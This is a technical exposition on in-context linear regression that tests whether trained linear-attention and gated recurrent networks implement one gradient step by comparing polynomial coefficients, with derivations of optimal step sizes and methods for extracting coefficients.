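# Testing whether a trained network runs a known learning algorithm by comparing polynomial coefficients

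## The regression task, the gradient step and the networks involved

In-context learning means solving a new task from examples in a neural network's input, without changing the network's weights. Large language models made this familiar, since a model trained only to predict the next word will often continue a pattern of translation or classification after two or three demonstrations in the prompt. The examples act as temporary training data, from which the network has to extract a rule and apply it to a new case. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this is more than a changed output for a changed input. Accuracy figures alone don't show which procedure a network uses to predict from the examples.

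For the narrow class of networks that compute only sums and products, there is an unusually direct way to test whether a trained network runs a known learning algorithm. The output of such a network is a polynomial in its inputs, and the coefficients determine that polynomial completely. Some learning algorithms are also polynomials in their data, so one can compare the network and the algorithm coefficient by coefficient instead of comparing their predictions on a sample of inputs. The main example is a recurrent network trained on linear regression, whose coefficients were nearly equal to those of a single step of gradient descent.

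### The task

In in-context linear regression, each sequence has its own hidden linear rule y = Wx, with W drawn at random. The network receives n example tokens z = (x, y), each joining an input vector x of dimension d to its output y, followed by a query token (x_query, 0), where the zero fills the place of the output. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its output at the query is close to W x_query on average over many sequences. Because W changes from one sequence to the next, the weights cannot store it and can only store a method for predicting the output from the examples.

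Take d = 1 and two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query (3, 0). The hidden rule is y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. Quite different procedures give a sensible guess:

- Copying the output of the nearest example gives 4.
- Least squares, which picks the slope with the smallest total squared error, gives (1·2 + 2·4)/(1² + 2²) = 2 and predicts 6.
- One step of gradient descent from zero, with step size 0.1, predicts 3.
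- A second such step brings the prediction to 4.5.

Linear regression suits the question because statisticians already know natural ways to solve it. Zhao lists least squares for clean data, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) for noisy data, and gradient descent when computation is limited. Researchers can then ask which of these methods a trained network emulates.

### One gradient step from zero weights

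Gradient descent needs a loss to descend. For a candidate matrix W, the squared-error loss on the examples is

L(W) = ½ Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − W xᵢ‖²,

where the sum runs over the n examples. Its gradient with respect to W is −Σᵢ (yᵢ − W xᵢ) xᵢᵀ. A gradient step subtracts η times the gradient, η being the step size:

W₁ = W₀ + η Σᵢ (yᵢ − W₀ xᵢ) xᵢᵀ.

Now start from W₀ = 0. Every initial prediction is zero, so the error on each example is just yᵢ, and the update shrinks to W₁ = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ. Applying W₁ to the query gives the one-step prediction:

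ŷ = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ x_query.

Each example contributes its output yᵢ to the prediction, scaled by the inner product of its input with the query. In the small example, the sum of x·y is 1·2 + 2·4 = 10, so W₁ = 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the prediction is 1 × 3 = 3.

That is only half the right answer. With η = 0.2 the same step would give exactly 6, but only because 0.2 equals 1/(1² + 2²) for these examples. If the examples were (1, 2) and (1, 2), still on the line y = 2x, the ideal step size would be ½, and η = 0.2 would give only 2.4. A network with fixed weights that runs this procedure has to use one η for every sequence, so the best it can do is use the optimal step size η*, which minimises the expected error over tasks.

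Papers scale the loss differently, so their step sizes may not be directly comparable. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) divides the loss by n, so its η is n times as large for the same step.

Let S be the sum of xᵢ xᵢᵀ over the examples. The least-squares matrix is (Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ) S⁻¹, which is the gradient-step matrix with the fixed number η replaced by the inverse of S. Inverting S requires division, which sums and products alone cannot compute exactly. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) constructs a two-layer attention network that computes the least-squares line for scalar inputs, using layer normalisation to divide. Layer normalisation divides a vector by the standard deviation of its own entries. The network's weights put the variance of the inputs into two large entries and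 a very small multiple of the covariance of x and y into others. The standard deviation of the entries is then almost exactly proportional to the variance of the inputs, so layer normalisation divides covariance by variance, which gives the slope. A network trained with an ℓ1 penalty on its weights and the least-squares estimate as its target also used this construction.

Other procedures are closer to the gradient step. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses Mamba, a recurrent architecture whose input and output projections depend on the current token. The paper uses the same task, with the same zero in the query token, and proves an upper bound on the trained layer's loss that falls as 1/n, comparable to the bound for a transformer. The trained layer also adds up products yᵢxᵢ, but it gives older examples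 less weight, so in a long sequence the first example counts for about half as much as the last. Before the final scaling, the weighted sum for the two examples above is 6.66 in the order given and 5.41 with the examples swapped, whereas one gradient step gives 10 both times. Part of this difference is built in, because Jiang and colleagues fixed the decay rate in advance and trained only the projections. Comparable bounds are also weaker evidence than equal losses. Even so, someone who saw only how the loss falls with n would have little reason to suspect that the order of the examples matters in one network and not in the other.

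### Linear self-attention and the gated recurrent network

Self-attention is the component through which transformers combine information from different tokens. The standard version passes its weights through a softmax, which exponentiates them and makes them sum to one. Linear self-attention leaves the softmax out. Its output at position t is

outₜ = ( Σ_{s ≤ t} (W_V z_s)(W_K z_s)ᵀ ) W_Q zₜ.

The three matrices turn each token z into a value W_V z, a key W_K z and a query W_Q z. The layer sums the value-key products of the tokens so far and multiplies the resulting matrix by the current query. *Learning in the Recurrent State* (Tian, Sushma and colleagues, 2024) describes the same layer as a running update. At each token, the layer adds the new value-key product to a stored matrix and then multiplies that matrix by the query, so it doesn't need to keep the old tokens.

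The formula has the same form as the one-step prediction. If W_K and W_Q pick out the x part of a token and W_V picks out the y part times η, the stored matrix is η Σ y xᵀ and the output at the query is η Σ y xᵀ x_query. In the small example, the stored number is 0.2 after the first token and 1.0 after the second. The query token adds nothing to the sum because its y is zero, so the output is 1.0 × 3 = 3. Von Oswald and colleagues gave a construction of this kind, and the weights of the single attention layers they trained matched it after a correction for scale.

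The second network is recurrent: it carries a state vector h from token to token. Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, studied a simplified design in which each token updates the state and the output then depends on the state alone:

h ← λ ⊙ h + g_in(z), output = D g_out(h).

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vector λ holds one decay factor per neuron, and D is a matrix that forms the final sums. The two gating functions each multiply a pair of linear functions:

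g_in(z) = (A z) ⊙ (B z), g_out(h) = (E h) ⊙ (F h).

In practice, z has an extra entry fixed at 1, so that one of the two factors in g_in can be a constant. Each neuron's decay factor λ determines how much past input it retains. A neuron with λ = 1 is a memory neuron, which sums its inputs over all past tokens, while a neuron with λ = 0 is a query neuron, which holds only the current token's input. Values in between give a fading memory.

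### Why these networks are polynomials of fixed degree

Both networks only add and multiply, and their weights are constant after training, so each output is a polynomial in the token entries. A monomial is a product of input variables, such as x₁²y₁, and its degree is the number of factors, which is three in this example.

In linear self-attention, every term is the product of one entry each from a value, a key and a query, all of which are linear in a token. Every monomial therefore has degree three, and a longer sequence only adds more monomials of that degree. *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) gives the full expansion, in which each monomial takes two factors from one token in the sequence and one from the token at the output position ("lightning" is another name for linear self-attention). Each further layer multiplies the degree by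 three, so two layers give degree 9 and three give 27 (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024, *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*).

In the gated network, the input gating multiplies two linear functions of the token, which gives degree two. The recurrence only scales by constants and adds, so the degree stays the same. The output gating multiplies two linear functions of the state, which raises the degree to four. The constant entry also allows lower-degree terms. The gated network can therefore produce terms that no linear attention layer or single gradient step contains. This helps the test because, if those terms are missing after training, the architecture cannot be the reason.

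The argument fails if a network contains a softmax, a sigmoid or layer normalisation, because none of these is a polynomial. Most recurrent and attention networks used in practice have at least one of them.

A polynomial over a whole sequence has many variables, so it is easier to write down the instantaneous function, which maps one token to the output when the network starts from an empty state (h = 0). The gated network then computes D g_out(g_in(z)), and the attention layer computes (W_V z)(W_K z)ᵀ(W_Q z). The single token serves as both example and query, so one gradient step gives η y xᵀx, or η x²y when d = 1.

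Training never scores an input like this, in which a single token with nonzero y serves as both example and query, because the loss covers only the output at the query, where y = 0. The coefficients are still valid, since they do not depend on the input. In the full expansion, a factor that came from an example can be distinguished from one that came from the query. In the instantaneous function both come from the same token, so terms that differ only in this respect merge into one coefficient and the distinction is lost. For attention over two or more tokens, Alexandr and colleagues proved the corresponding fact that every single-token coefficient is a linear combination of the coefficients that mix tokens.

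### How the gated network reproduces attention

The gated network can compute attention in the small example with just two neurons, although it has no stored matrix and no explicit queries. A memory neuron receives x·y, and a query neuron receives x·1, where the 1 comes from the constant entry. The output gating multiplies the two neurons, and D scales the result by η = 0.1.

| Token | Memory neuron | Query neuron | Output |
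|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| (2, 4) | 10 | 2 | 2.0 |
| (3, 0) | 10 | 3 | 3.0 |

Only the last output counts for the task, and it equals the one-step prediction. The instantaneous function is 0.1 · (xy) · x = 0.1 x²y, as it should be. Changing the memory neuron's decay factor from 1 to 0.7 lowers the prediction from 3 to about 1.97 but leaves the instantaneous function the same, because an empty state has nothing to decay. The instantaneous function alone therefore cannot show whether the network runs the learning algorithm.

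Zucchet and colleagues gave the general version for any linear attention layer with square matrices W_V, W_K and W_Q. Each token contains x and y and has total length m.

1. For each pair (i, j), a memory neuron receives the i-th entry of the value times the j-th entry of the key. These m² neurons accumulate the whole value-key matrix.
2. For each j, a query neuron receives the j-th entry of the query times the constant 1. There are m of these.
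3. The output gating multiplies memory neuron (i, j) by query neuron j, and D adds the products over j. The result is the i-th entry of the matrix-vector product, which is the attention layer's output.

The match is exact and holds for sequences of any length. (A warning for anyone coding this from the paper's appendix: the index conditions printed for the two output-gating matrices look like slips. The first matrix should select all m² memory neurons, not just the first m, and the second should pair a memory neuron with a query neuron whenever their indices agree modulo m.)

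The construction is wasteful. It uses m² + m neurons, and the output gating alone needs on the order of m⁴ weights, compared with 3m² for the attention layer. Tian and colleagues designed a recurrent layer that forms the products y xᵀ directly and uses on the order of m² learned numbers. The gated network itself can also be built with fewer neurons. If W_V is invertible, one can rewrite the layer so that keys equal values, which makes the value-key matrix symmetric and reduces the number of memory neurons to m(m + 1)/2. In the regression task the matrices have low rank instead, because keys and queries use only x and values use only y, and the count falls further. With three-dimensional x and y, the network needs 12 neurons instead of 42.

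With this much slack, many different weight settings compute the same function. Reordering the neurons leaves the function unchanged, as does doubling a row in one gating matrix and halving the matching row in the other, or mixing the query neurons by any invertible matrix and undoing the mixing at the output. Zucchet and colleagues concluded that recovering exact weights is nearly impossible, so comparing weights directly, which worked for a single attention layer, is a poor guide here. All of these settings produce the same polynomial, so comparing its coefficients avoids this problem.

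### The test, step by step

Zucchet and colleagues introduced the coefficient comparison in this setting. They compared the network's coefficients first with those of an attention layer that the network had learned to imitate, and then with those of the gradient step. They did not rely on equal loss alone because it shows agreement only on inputs like those in training, whereas matching coefficients also show agreement on inputs well outside that range.

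The test runs in this order:

1. Write the learning algorithm as a polynomial in the entries of one token. This is the reference polynomial.
2. Extract the coefficients of the trained network's instantaneous function.
3. Check how the network combines tokens over time, starting with the decay factors of the neurons that affect the output.
4. Compare the two sets of coefficients, term by term and through the polynomial distance, which is the normalised Euclidean distance between the two coefficient vectors.
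5. Interpret the residual terms, the monomials that have nonzero coefficients in the network's polynomial and do not occur in the reference.
6. Decide what the match proves. Two networks can compute the same polynomial by different internal routes, so agreement between functions is not yet agreement between mechanisms.

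## Writing the learning algorithm as a polynomial

Anyone running the test should write down the reference polynomial, including its numerical coefficients, before extracting any coefficients from the network. Otherwise the step size η is a free parameter, and any network with the right three terms and equal coefficients would match gradient descent for some step size. If η is instead fixed from the training distribution, the comparison tests the size of the coefficients as well as their pattern.

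The pattern comes from the instantaneous function of one gradient step, η y xᵀx. With three-dimensional x and y, its first output is

η y₁ (x₁² + x₂² + x₃²).

A polynomial of degree at most four in the six variables x₁, x₂, x₃, y₁, y₂, y₃ has 210 coefficients, and a large enough gated network could make any of them nonzero. In the reference polynomial for the first output, the coefficients on x₁²y₁, x₂²y₁ and x₃²y₁ all equal η, and the other 207 are zero. The second and third outputs have the same form, with y₂ and y₃ in place of y₁.

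### The optimal step size

In their regression experiment, Zucchet and colleagues used n = 12 examples with d = 3. They drew the input entries uniformly between −√3 and √3, so their variance is σ² = 1, and the entries of W from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3. Each output then has variance 1, and the labels have no noise.

Since yᵢ = W xᵢ, the sum Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ equals WS, with S = Σᵢ xᵢ xᵢᵀ as before. The one-step prediction is therefore ηWS x_query, and its error is W(I − ηS) x_query. The entries of W and of x_query are independent with mean zero, so averaging the squared error over both leaves, up to a constant factor,

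Tr E[(I − ηS)²] = d − 2η Tr E[S] + η² Tr E[S²].

This is a parabola in η with its lowest point at

η* = Tr E[S] / Tr E[S²].

Both traces are easy to compute. The trace of S is the sum of the squares of all nd input entries, so its expectation is ndσ². The trace of S² is the sum of (xᵢ · xⱼ)² over all ordered pairs of examples:

- Each of the n(n − 1) pairs of different examples contributes dσ⁴ on average.
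- Each of the n pairs of an example with itself contributes E‖x‖⁴ = dκσ⁴ + d(d − 1)σ⁴, where κ is the fourth moment of an input entry divided by σ⁴.

The total is ndσ⁴(n + d + κ − 2), and so

η* = 1 / (σ²(n + d + κ − 2)).

(Zucchet and colleagues derive the uniform case in their appendix. The last term of their next-to-last line lacks a factor d, but the final formula is right.)

A uniform distribution has κ = 9/5, so the denominator is 12 + 3 − 1/5 = 14.8 and η* = 0.0676. Gaussian inputs have κ = 3, which gives η* = 1/16 = 0.0625. Inputs that take only the values 1 and −1 have κ = 1, the smallest possible value, which gives η* = 1/14 = 0.0714. All three distributions have the same mean and variance, but η* differs by 8% between the uniform and Gaussian cases. Someone who applied the Gaussian formula from the theoretical literature to a network trained on uniform inputs would therefore report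 a mismatch caused entirely by the wrong reference.

The best step size η* also depends on the number of examples. For 24 uniform examples it is 1/26.8 = 0.0373, but a network trained on sequences of 12 keeps the same coefficient for sequences of any length. The variance of W cancels out of η*. Zucchet and colleagues doubled that variance in their validation tasks, which doubles the expected loss of the gradient step but does not change its optimal size.

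The scaling of the loss can also cause a false mismatch. *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation* (Li, Rawat and Oymak, 2024) gives the Gaussian value as 1/(n + d + 1), which is 1/16 = 0.0625 here. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) gives n/(n + d + 1), or 0.75, because it averages the loss over the examples. Dividing 0.75 by n = 12 gives the same 0.0625. Label noise does change the value. In the formula of Li and colleagues, noise of variance τ² adds τ² to the denominator when inputs and task weights have variance 1, so noisier labels require a smaller step.

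### What the loss hides

For the uniform case, putting the constants back gives an expected loss per output of

½(1 − 2nη + n(n + d − 1/5) η²).

This equals ½(1 − 12/14.8) = 0.0946 at η*. Zucchet and colleagues report 0.0947 for the optimal step, and the difference is presumably sampling error. For scale, a network that always answered zero would have a loss of 0.5, and least squares would have a loss of 0, because twelve noise-free examples determine a rule in three dimensions exactly.

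With any other step size the loss rises by

½ · n · (n + d − 1/5)(η − η*)²,

which for these numbers is 88.8 (η − η*)². Suppose a network has coefficients of 0.0681 instead of 0.0676, an error of 0.8%, which is about the size of the error in the trained network. The excess loss is then about 0.00003, or less than a thirtieth of one percent of the loss. The loss of a single random sequence varies so much that it would take at least nine million independent sequences to bring the standard error of the average down to that size. (Comparing the network and the gradient step on the same sequences would take fewer.) The coefficients show the same error directly, in the third significant digit.

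Larger errors in η also have little effect on the loss. Using the Gaussian step size on uniform inputs raises the loss by 0.0023, or 2.4%, and η has to be wrong by 48% before the loss doubles. The loss is a parabola in η, so it changes slowly near its minimum. Two networks with practically equal losses can therefore have visibly different coefficients, which makes a near-equal loss weak evidence about the step size.

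### When one step is the best a single layer can do

So far the gradient step is only one candidate among several. It has a better claim to be the reference, because several theorems identify it, or a slight generalisation of it, as the optimum for one layer of linear self-attention. The generalisation is the preconditioned step, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix P instead of the number η:

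ŷ = Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ P x_query.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved the plain version in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*. They assume a single scalar output, inputs and task weights from a standard Gaussian distribution, and Gaussian label noise. Under these assumptions, all settings of the layer's weights that minimise the expected loss give the same predictor, which is one gradient step from zero with a particular η.

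The proof starts from ridge regression, the best possible predictor for this noisy task. Up to a constant, the loss is the expected squared distance between the weight vector that the layer effectively applies to the query and the ridge solution. The layer cannot compute the ridge solution because that requires a matrix inverse. Mahankali and colleagues show that replacing the ridge solution with η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ in this expression changes the loss only by another constant. This step relies on two symmetries. Changing the sign of the task weights and the noise makes every average with an odd number of y factors vanish, and rotating the inputs forces the remaining matrices to be multiples of the identity. The layer therefore minimizes the loss by outputting the gradient step, which is the closest it can get to ridge regression. As the noise goes to zero, with at least d examples, their formula for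 η becomes Tr E[S] / Tr E[S²], as above.

The result also extends to nonlinear targets. If the hidden function comes from a family whose distribution is unchanged by rotations of the input and by a change of sign, such as neural networks with random Gaussian weights, the optimal layer still performs one gradient step for linear regression, possibly with a different η. The three-term pattern is therefore weak evidence that the training tasks were linear, since it depends more on the architecture and the distribution of the inputs.

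When the inputs have unequal variances or are correlated, the plain step is no longer optimal. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, take Gaussian inputs with an arbitrary covariance matrix, standard Gaussian task weights and no noise. The optimal P then has the same principal directions as the covariance matrix. In a direction where the inputs have variance λᵢ, P multiplies by

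1 / ((n + 1)λᵢ + Σₖ λₖ),

after conversion to a sum over examples. With all variances equal to 1 this is 1/(n + d + 1) once more.

Training might never find a global minimum. For the same data, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to the predictor that Ahn and colleagues identified. The proof requires a small initialisation, balanced between the layer's two merged weight matrices, and uses the exact expected loss instead of a finite batch of tasks.

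Li and colleagues cover uniform inputs, which none of these three does, because they assume only that all odd moments of the inputs, the task weights and any noise vanish. Under this assumption, the lowest loss of a linear attention layer equals the lowest loss of a preconditioned step. If the loss has a unique minimum in P, the predictors that reach this lowest loss are also the same. For independent, identically distributed input entries with a symmetric distribution, minimising over P gives P = E[S] E[S²]⁻¹. Both matrices are multiples of the identity, so P = η*I, which is the plain step with the step size derived above.

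Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a gated state-space layer, a recurrent relative of linear attention that can weight examples by position. If the examples are independent given the task and the query, equal weights are optimal. The gated recurrent network is more flexible than that layer, since it can also produce terms of degree four and terms without y. For the training data of Zucchet and colleagues, a sign argument extends the result to it:

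- Changing the sign of the query input changes the sign of the right answer. A term can correlate with the answer only if it has an odd number of factors from the query.
- Changing the sign of one example's input also changes the sign of that example's output, and leaves the answer alone. A useful term therefore has an even number of factors from each example.
- Changing the sign of the first row of W changes the first answer and every y₁. Doing the same to another row changes only y₂ or y₃. A useful term for the first output has an odd number of y₁ factors and an even number of each of the others.

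Each recurrent neuron sums terms with at most two factors, both from the same token, and the output gating multiplies two such neurons. The only products that meet all three conditions multiply y₁ and an entry of x from one example by an entry of x from the query. All other products are uncorrelated with the answer and with these products, so including them can only raise the expected loss. The distribution is also symmetric across examples and across coordinates, and it stays the same when the sign of one coordinate is changed everywhere, which rules out products of different coordinates. This leaves one gradient step with η*. A single-layer gated network therefore cannot have an expected loss below 0.0946 on this task.

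All of this concerns networks without a softmax and data with strong symmetries. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) presents the one-step construction as a theoretical baseline, but cautions that practical transformers violate its assumptions and that it should not be used to explain their in-context learning.

### The polynomials of rival algorithms

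A network that fails to match the plain step may match another algorithm, so it helps to write out the polynomials for other algorithms before the comparison. In the table, r is x₁² + x₂² + x₃², and w₀ is the first row of a starting weight matrix W₀.

| Algorithm | First output on a single token | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| One step from zero | η y₁ r | 3 |
| One preconditioned step | y₁ xᵀP x | 3 |
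| One step from W₀ | η y₁ r + w₀·x − η (w₀·x) r | 3 |
| Two steps from zero | 2η y₁ r − η² y₁ r² | 5 |
| Ridge regression, penalty τ | y₁ r / (r + τ) | not a polynomial |

**A preconditioned step** keeps every term linear in y₁ and quadratic in x, but the coefficients on x₁²y₁, x₂²y₁ and x₃²y₁ become the diagonal entries of P, which may differ. Mixed terms such as x₁x₂y₁ have coefficient P₁₂ + P₂₁. On a single token, the off-diagonal entries affect the polynomial only through these sums, so P and its transpose give the same polynomial.

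For Gaussian inputs with variances 2, ½ and ½, again with n = 12, and standard Gaussian task weights, the formula of Ahn and colleagues gives 1/29 ≈ 0.034 for the first coefficient and 1/9.5 ≈ 0.105 for the other two. If the variances are all 1 but x₁ and x₂ have correlation ½, the coefficients on the squares are 0.075, 0.075 and 0.0625, and the coefficient on x₁x₂y₁ is −0.061.

The reference coefficients also depend on the distribution of the task weights. Mahankali and colleagues treat the case where the covariance of the task weights is the inverse of the input covariance, so directions with small inputs have large weights. P is then a multiple of the inverse input covariance. For variances 2, ½ and ½ without noise, the coefficients are 0.031, 0.125 and 0.125, which differ noticeably from those in the first example, although the inputs are the same.

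A related alternative algorithm gives each example its own weight ωᵢ in the sum. On a single token, this only rescales the coefficients, so the instantaneous function is the same as for an unweighted step of a different size.

**A nonzero starting weight** adds terms without y, because the step now corrects an initial guess W₀x. These are the linear term w₀·x and the cubic term −η(w₀·x)r. With three-dimensional x, they expand into up to three linear and nine cubic terms, whose coefficients are related. For example, the coefficient on x₁³ must be −η times the coefficient on x₁. Someone who finds terms without y in a trained network can use this relation to check whether a starting weight explains them.

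Such a starting weight is useful when the training tasks have something in common. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (Zhang, Wu and Bartlett, 2024) studies tasks whose weights vary around a nonzero mean. It proves that linear attention alone has a higher minimum loss on these tasks than linear attention followed by a linear feedforward layer. The gap grows with the square of the mean's size and shrinks no faster than 1/n. The combined block reaches its minimum loss by taking one preconditioned step from a learned starting weight.

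They also trained small GPT-2 models, with the usual softmax, on 20-dimensional inputs. When the task weights were centred at zero, the loss was 0.003 with feedforward layers and 0.024 without them. When every weight was centred at 10, the loss was 0.013 with feedforward layers and 8.871 without them. The gated recurrent network can produce the extra terms in a single layer because its tokens include a constant entry. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, the mean of W is zero, so the best starting weight is also zero.

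**Several steps** produce higher powers of S. Write B for Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ. Each step replaces W by W + η(B − WS), and starting from zero this gives

W₁ = ηB,
W₂ = B(2η − η²S),
W₃ = B(3η − 3η²S + η³S²),

where a plain number inside the brackets stands for that multiple of the identity. The signs alternate, and the coefficients are binomial. With the two examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.1, B is 10 and S is 5, so W₂ = 10 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 1.5 and the prediction at x = 3 is 4.5, as before.

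On a single token, k steps of gradient descent give y₁(1 − (1 − ηr)ᵏ), which has degree 2k + 1. Two steps need degree five, so a one-layer gated network, whose polynomial has degree at most four, cannot perform them exactly. Ahn and colleagues showed that L layers of linear attention, with most of their weights set to zero, perform L preconditioned steps. Huang and colleagues get several steps from one layer by having it append each intermediate weight vector to the sequence as a new token.

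**Ridge regression** computes B(S + τI)⁻¹ x_query. For a single token, this simplifies to y₁ r/(r + τ), which levels off at y₁ as r grows, whereas the gradient step keeps growing. No finite polynomial levels off this way, and expanding the expression in powers of r gives an infinite series, y₁(r/τ − r²/τ² + …), that converges only for r < τ. A network of sums and products can therefore only approximate ridge regression over a limited range of inputs, for example by taking many gradient steps or using Newton's method to compute the inverse.

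In both the multi-step polynomial and this series, the lowest-degree part is a constant times y₁r, which is the form of a single gradient step. Two steps of size η/2 and one step of size η agree in every term up to degree four and first differ at degree five. This doesn't matter for a one-layer gated network, which has no terms beyond degree four. But in a deeper network, a comparison that stops at degree four would not distinguish two half-size steps from one full step, so the reference and the extraction must both go up to the network's full degree.

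## Extracting the polynomial from a trained network

Each of the 210 coefficients of the trained network's polynomial is a sum of many products of weights, not a value stored in the network. If the network only adds and multiplies, computing these sums is routine and gives the exact coefficients. Any other network has to be approximated by a polynomial first, and the coefficients depend on the approximation used.

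### Multiplying out the weights

The instantaneous function of the gated network depends only on the gating matrices and D. Write aᵢ, bᵢ, eⱼ and fⱼ for the rows of A, B, E and F. For a single token z, the state and the k-th output are

hᵢ = (aᵢ·z)(bᵢ·z),
outₖ = Σⱼ Dₖⱼ (eⱼ·h)(fⱼ·h).

The expansion takes three steps:

1. For each recurrent neuron, multiply its two linear functions and collect equal monomials. The weight of x₁ in aᵢ times the weight of y₁ in bᵢ contributes to x₁y₁, and so does the reverse product. With six variables, each neuron ends up with 28 coefficients.
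2. For each output, add up the matrices Dₖⱼ eⱼ fⱼᵀ over j. The sum K turns the output into a quadratic form, hᵀKh.
3. Replace every product of two neurons in hᵀKh by the product of their polynomials, and collect equal monomials again.

Zucchet and colleagues used 80 recurrent neurons by default in the regression experiment, which gives 3,240 different products of two neurons. Each product takes at most 28 × 28 multiplications, so each output takes at most about 2.5 million, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

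A small example with d = 1 shows why one should collect terms before judging them. Let the two recurrent neurons compute h₁ = x·y and h₂ = x·1, and let two output-gating neurons compute (h₁ + h₂)² and (h₁ − h₂)², with weights 0.025 and −0.025 in D. Nothing in these weights looks like a gradient step with η = 0.1. The expansion gives

0.025 (xy + x)² = 0.025 x²y² + 0.05 x²y + 0.025 x²,
−0.025 (xy − x)² = −0.025 x²y² + 0.05 x²y − 0.025 x².

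The x²y² and x² terms cancel, leaving 0.1 x²y. If training had stopped at −0.024 instead of −0.025, the coefficient on x²y would be 0.098, and x²y² and x² would each have a coefficient of 0.001.

The matrix K is useful by itself. In a network that Zucchet and colleagues had trained to imitate an attention layer, three output-gating neurons did not fit the expected pattern. Their combined contribution to K had rank one, however, so a single neuron of the expected form could replace all three. (Merging neurons in this way usually raises the loss slightly, and fine-tuning brings it back down.)

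Interpretability researchers call each gating stage a bilinear layer, which is an entry-by-entry product of two linear functions with no activation function. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) shows that such a layer, although nonlinear, can be expressed using only linear operations and a third-order tensor, a three-way array of coefficients. Each entry measures how strongly a pair of inputs affects one output. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) multiplies this tensor by a chosen output direction to get a matrix of pairwise interactions, then splits that matrix into eigenvectors. For the product xy, the split is ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², which hides the product in the same way as the example above.

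Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, stress that this decomposition is equivalent to the layer's computation. They tried it on shallow image classifiers and small language models, and found that the language model TinyLlama-1.1B can be fine-tuned into a bilinear variant. The 2023 note left open whether bilinear layers stay competitive at larger scales.

### Recovering coefficients from outputs

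Someone without access to the weights can recover the polynomial by running the network on chosen tokens. The output at any token is a sum of 210 known monomials multiplied by unknown coefficients, so 210 well-chosen tokens give a linear system with one solution. The tokens need not resemble the training data. Using more than 210 tokens tests whether the network computes a polynomial of degree four. If no such polynomial fits all the outputs to within rounding error, the network has a higher degree than assumed or is not a polynomial.

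Derivatives at zero isolate one coefficient at a time. Differentiating 0.1 x²y twice by x and once by y gives 0.2, and dividing by 2! gives back 0.1. In general one divides by the factorial of each variable's exponent. Automatic differentiation computes such derivatives without approximation error, but it needs the network's code as well as its outputs. With outputs alone one can take differences, and for a polynomial the steps need not be small. When every other entry is zero and the degree is at most four, the coefficient on x²y is exactly

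¼ [f(1, 1) + f(−1, 1) − 2f(0, 1) − f(1, −1) − f(−1, −1) + 2f(0, −1)],

where f(x, y) is the output. For 0.1 x²y this is 0.4/4 = 0.1.

Expanding the weights is the best method where it is possible, since it involves no choice of tokens and no matrix to invert. However, it relies on a correct reading of the architecture. A forgotten bias or a transposed matrix produces a well-formed polynomial that describes a different network. Comparing the extracted polynomial with the network on a few hundred random tokens catches such errors and takes little compute. Solving the linear system suits a network that one can only query. Derivatives suit someone who wants only a handful of coefficients, such as the three in the reference and a few likely residual terms.

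### How many coefficients there are

Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *NN2Poly*, give the number of monomials in p variables up to degree Q as a sum over degrees T:

N = Σ_T C(p + T − 1, T), with T running from 0 to Q.

One token with six variables has 1 + 6 + 21 + 56 + 126 = 210 monomials up to degree four. The full context of the regression task has 75 variables, six for each of the 12 examples and three for the query. This gives 1 + 75 + 2,850 + 73,150 = 76,076 monomials up to degree three and about 1.5 million up to degree four. Even at degree three, the matrix of the linear system would have 5.8 billion entries and take 46 gigabytes in double precision. The gradient step uses 36 of these monomials for each output, one for every example and coordinate.

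If reordering the examples never changes the output, monomials that differ only in which examples they involve must have equal coefficients. For instance, the term y₁x₁ of the third example times the query's x₁ has the same coefficient as the corresponding term of the seventh. This symmetry makes the full problem manageable by reducing the 76,076 coefficients to 486.

If rotating or reflecting all the inputs together, including the query, also leaves the output unchanged, the inputs can enter the polynomial only through inner products, such as xᵢ·x_query, and 79 coefficients remain. If, in addition, rotating or reflecting all the example outputs y rotates or reflects the prediction in the same way, 12 coefficients remain, and one of them is the step size of the gradient step.

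The one-step reference has all these symmetries, but a trained network may not. Order has no effect in a linear attention layer without position information, but in the gated network this depends on the decay factors. Rotation symmetry is less certain, because inputs drawn uniformly from a cube are symmetric only under swapping coordinates and changing signs. Up to degree three, these weaker symmetries leave the same 79 coefficients. The first difference appears at degree four, where the sum of the fourth powers of the coordinates becomes a separate term. Training also introduces small errors that follow no symmetry. It is therefore safer to measure several coefficients that should be equal, and check whether they are, before averaging them.

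### Correlated monomials and the choice of norm

The polynomial distance weights all coefficients equally and ignores correlations between monomials, although monomials can be strongly correlated and differ in how much they affect the output. For inputs drawn uniformly with variance 1, the correlation between x and x³ is 0.92, and between x² and x⁴ it is 0.96. Errors in the coefficients of two correlated monomials can largely cancel in the output or reinforce each other, depending on their signs.

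Suppose two polynomials differ by ax + bx³, with a² + b² = 1, so that the distance between their coefficients is always 1. The root-mean-square difference between their outputs can still vary by a factor of six, from 0.36 when they differ by roughly 0.90x − 0.43x³ to 2.17 when they differ by roughly 0.43x + 0.90x³. When all powers up to x⁴ may differ, the factor is about 15.

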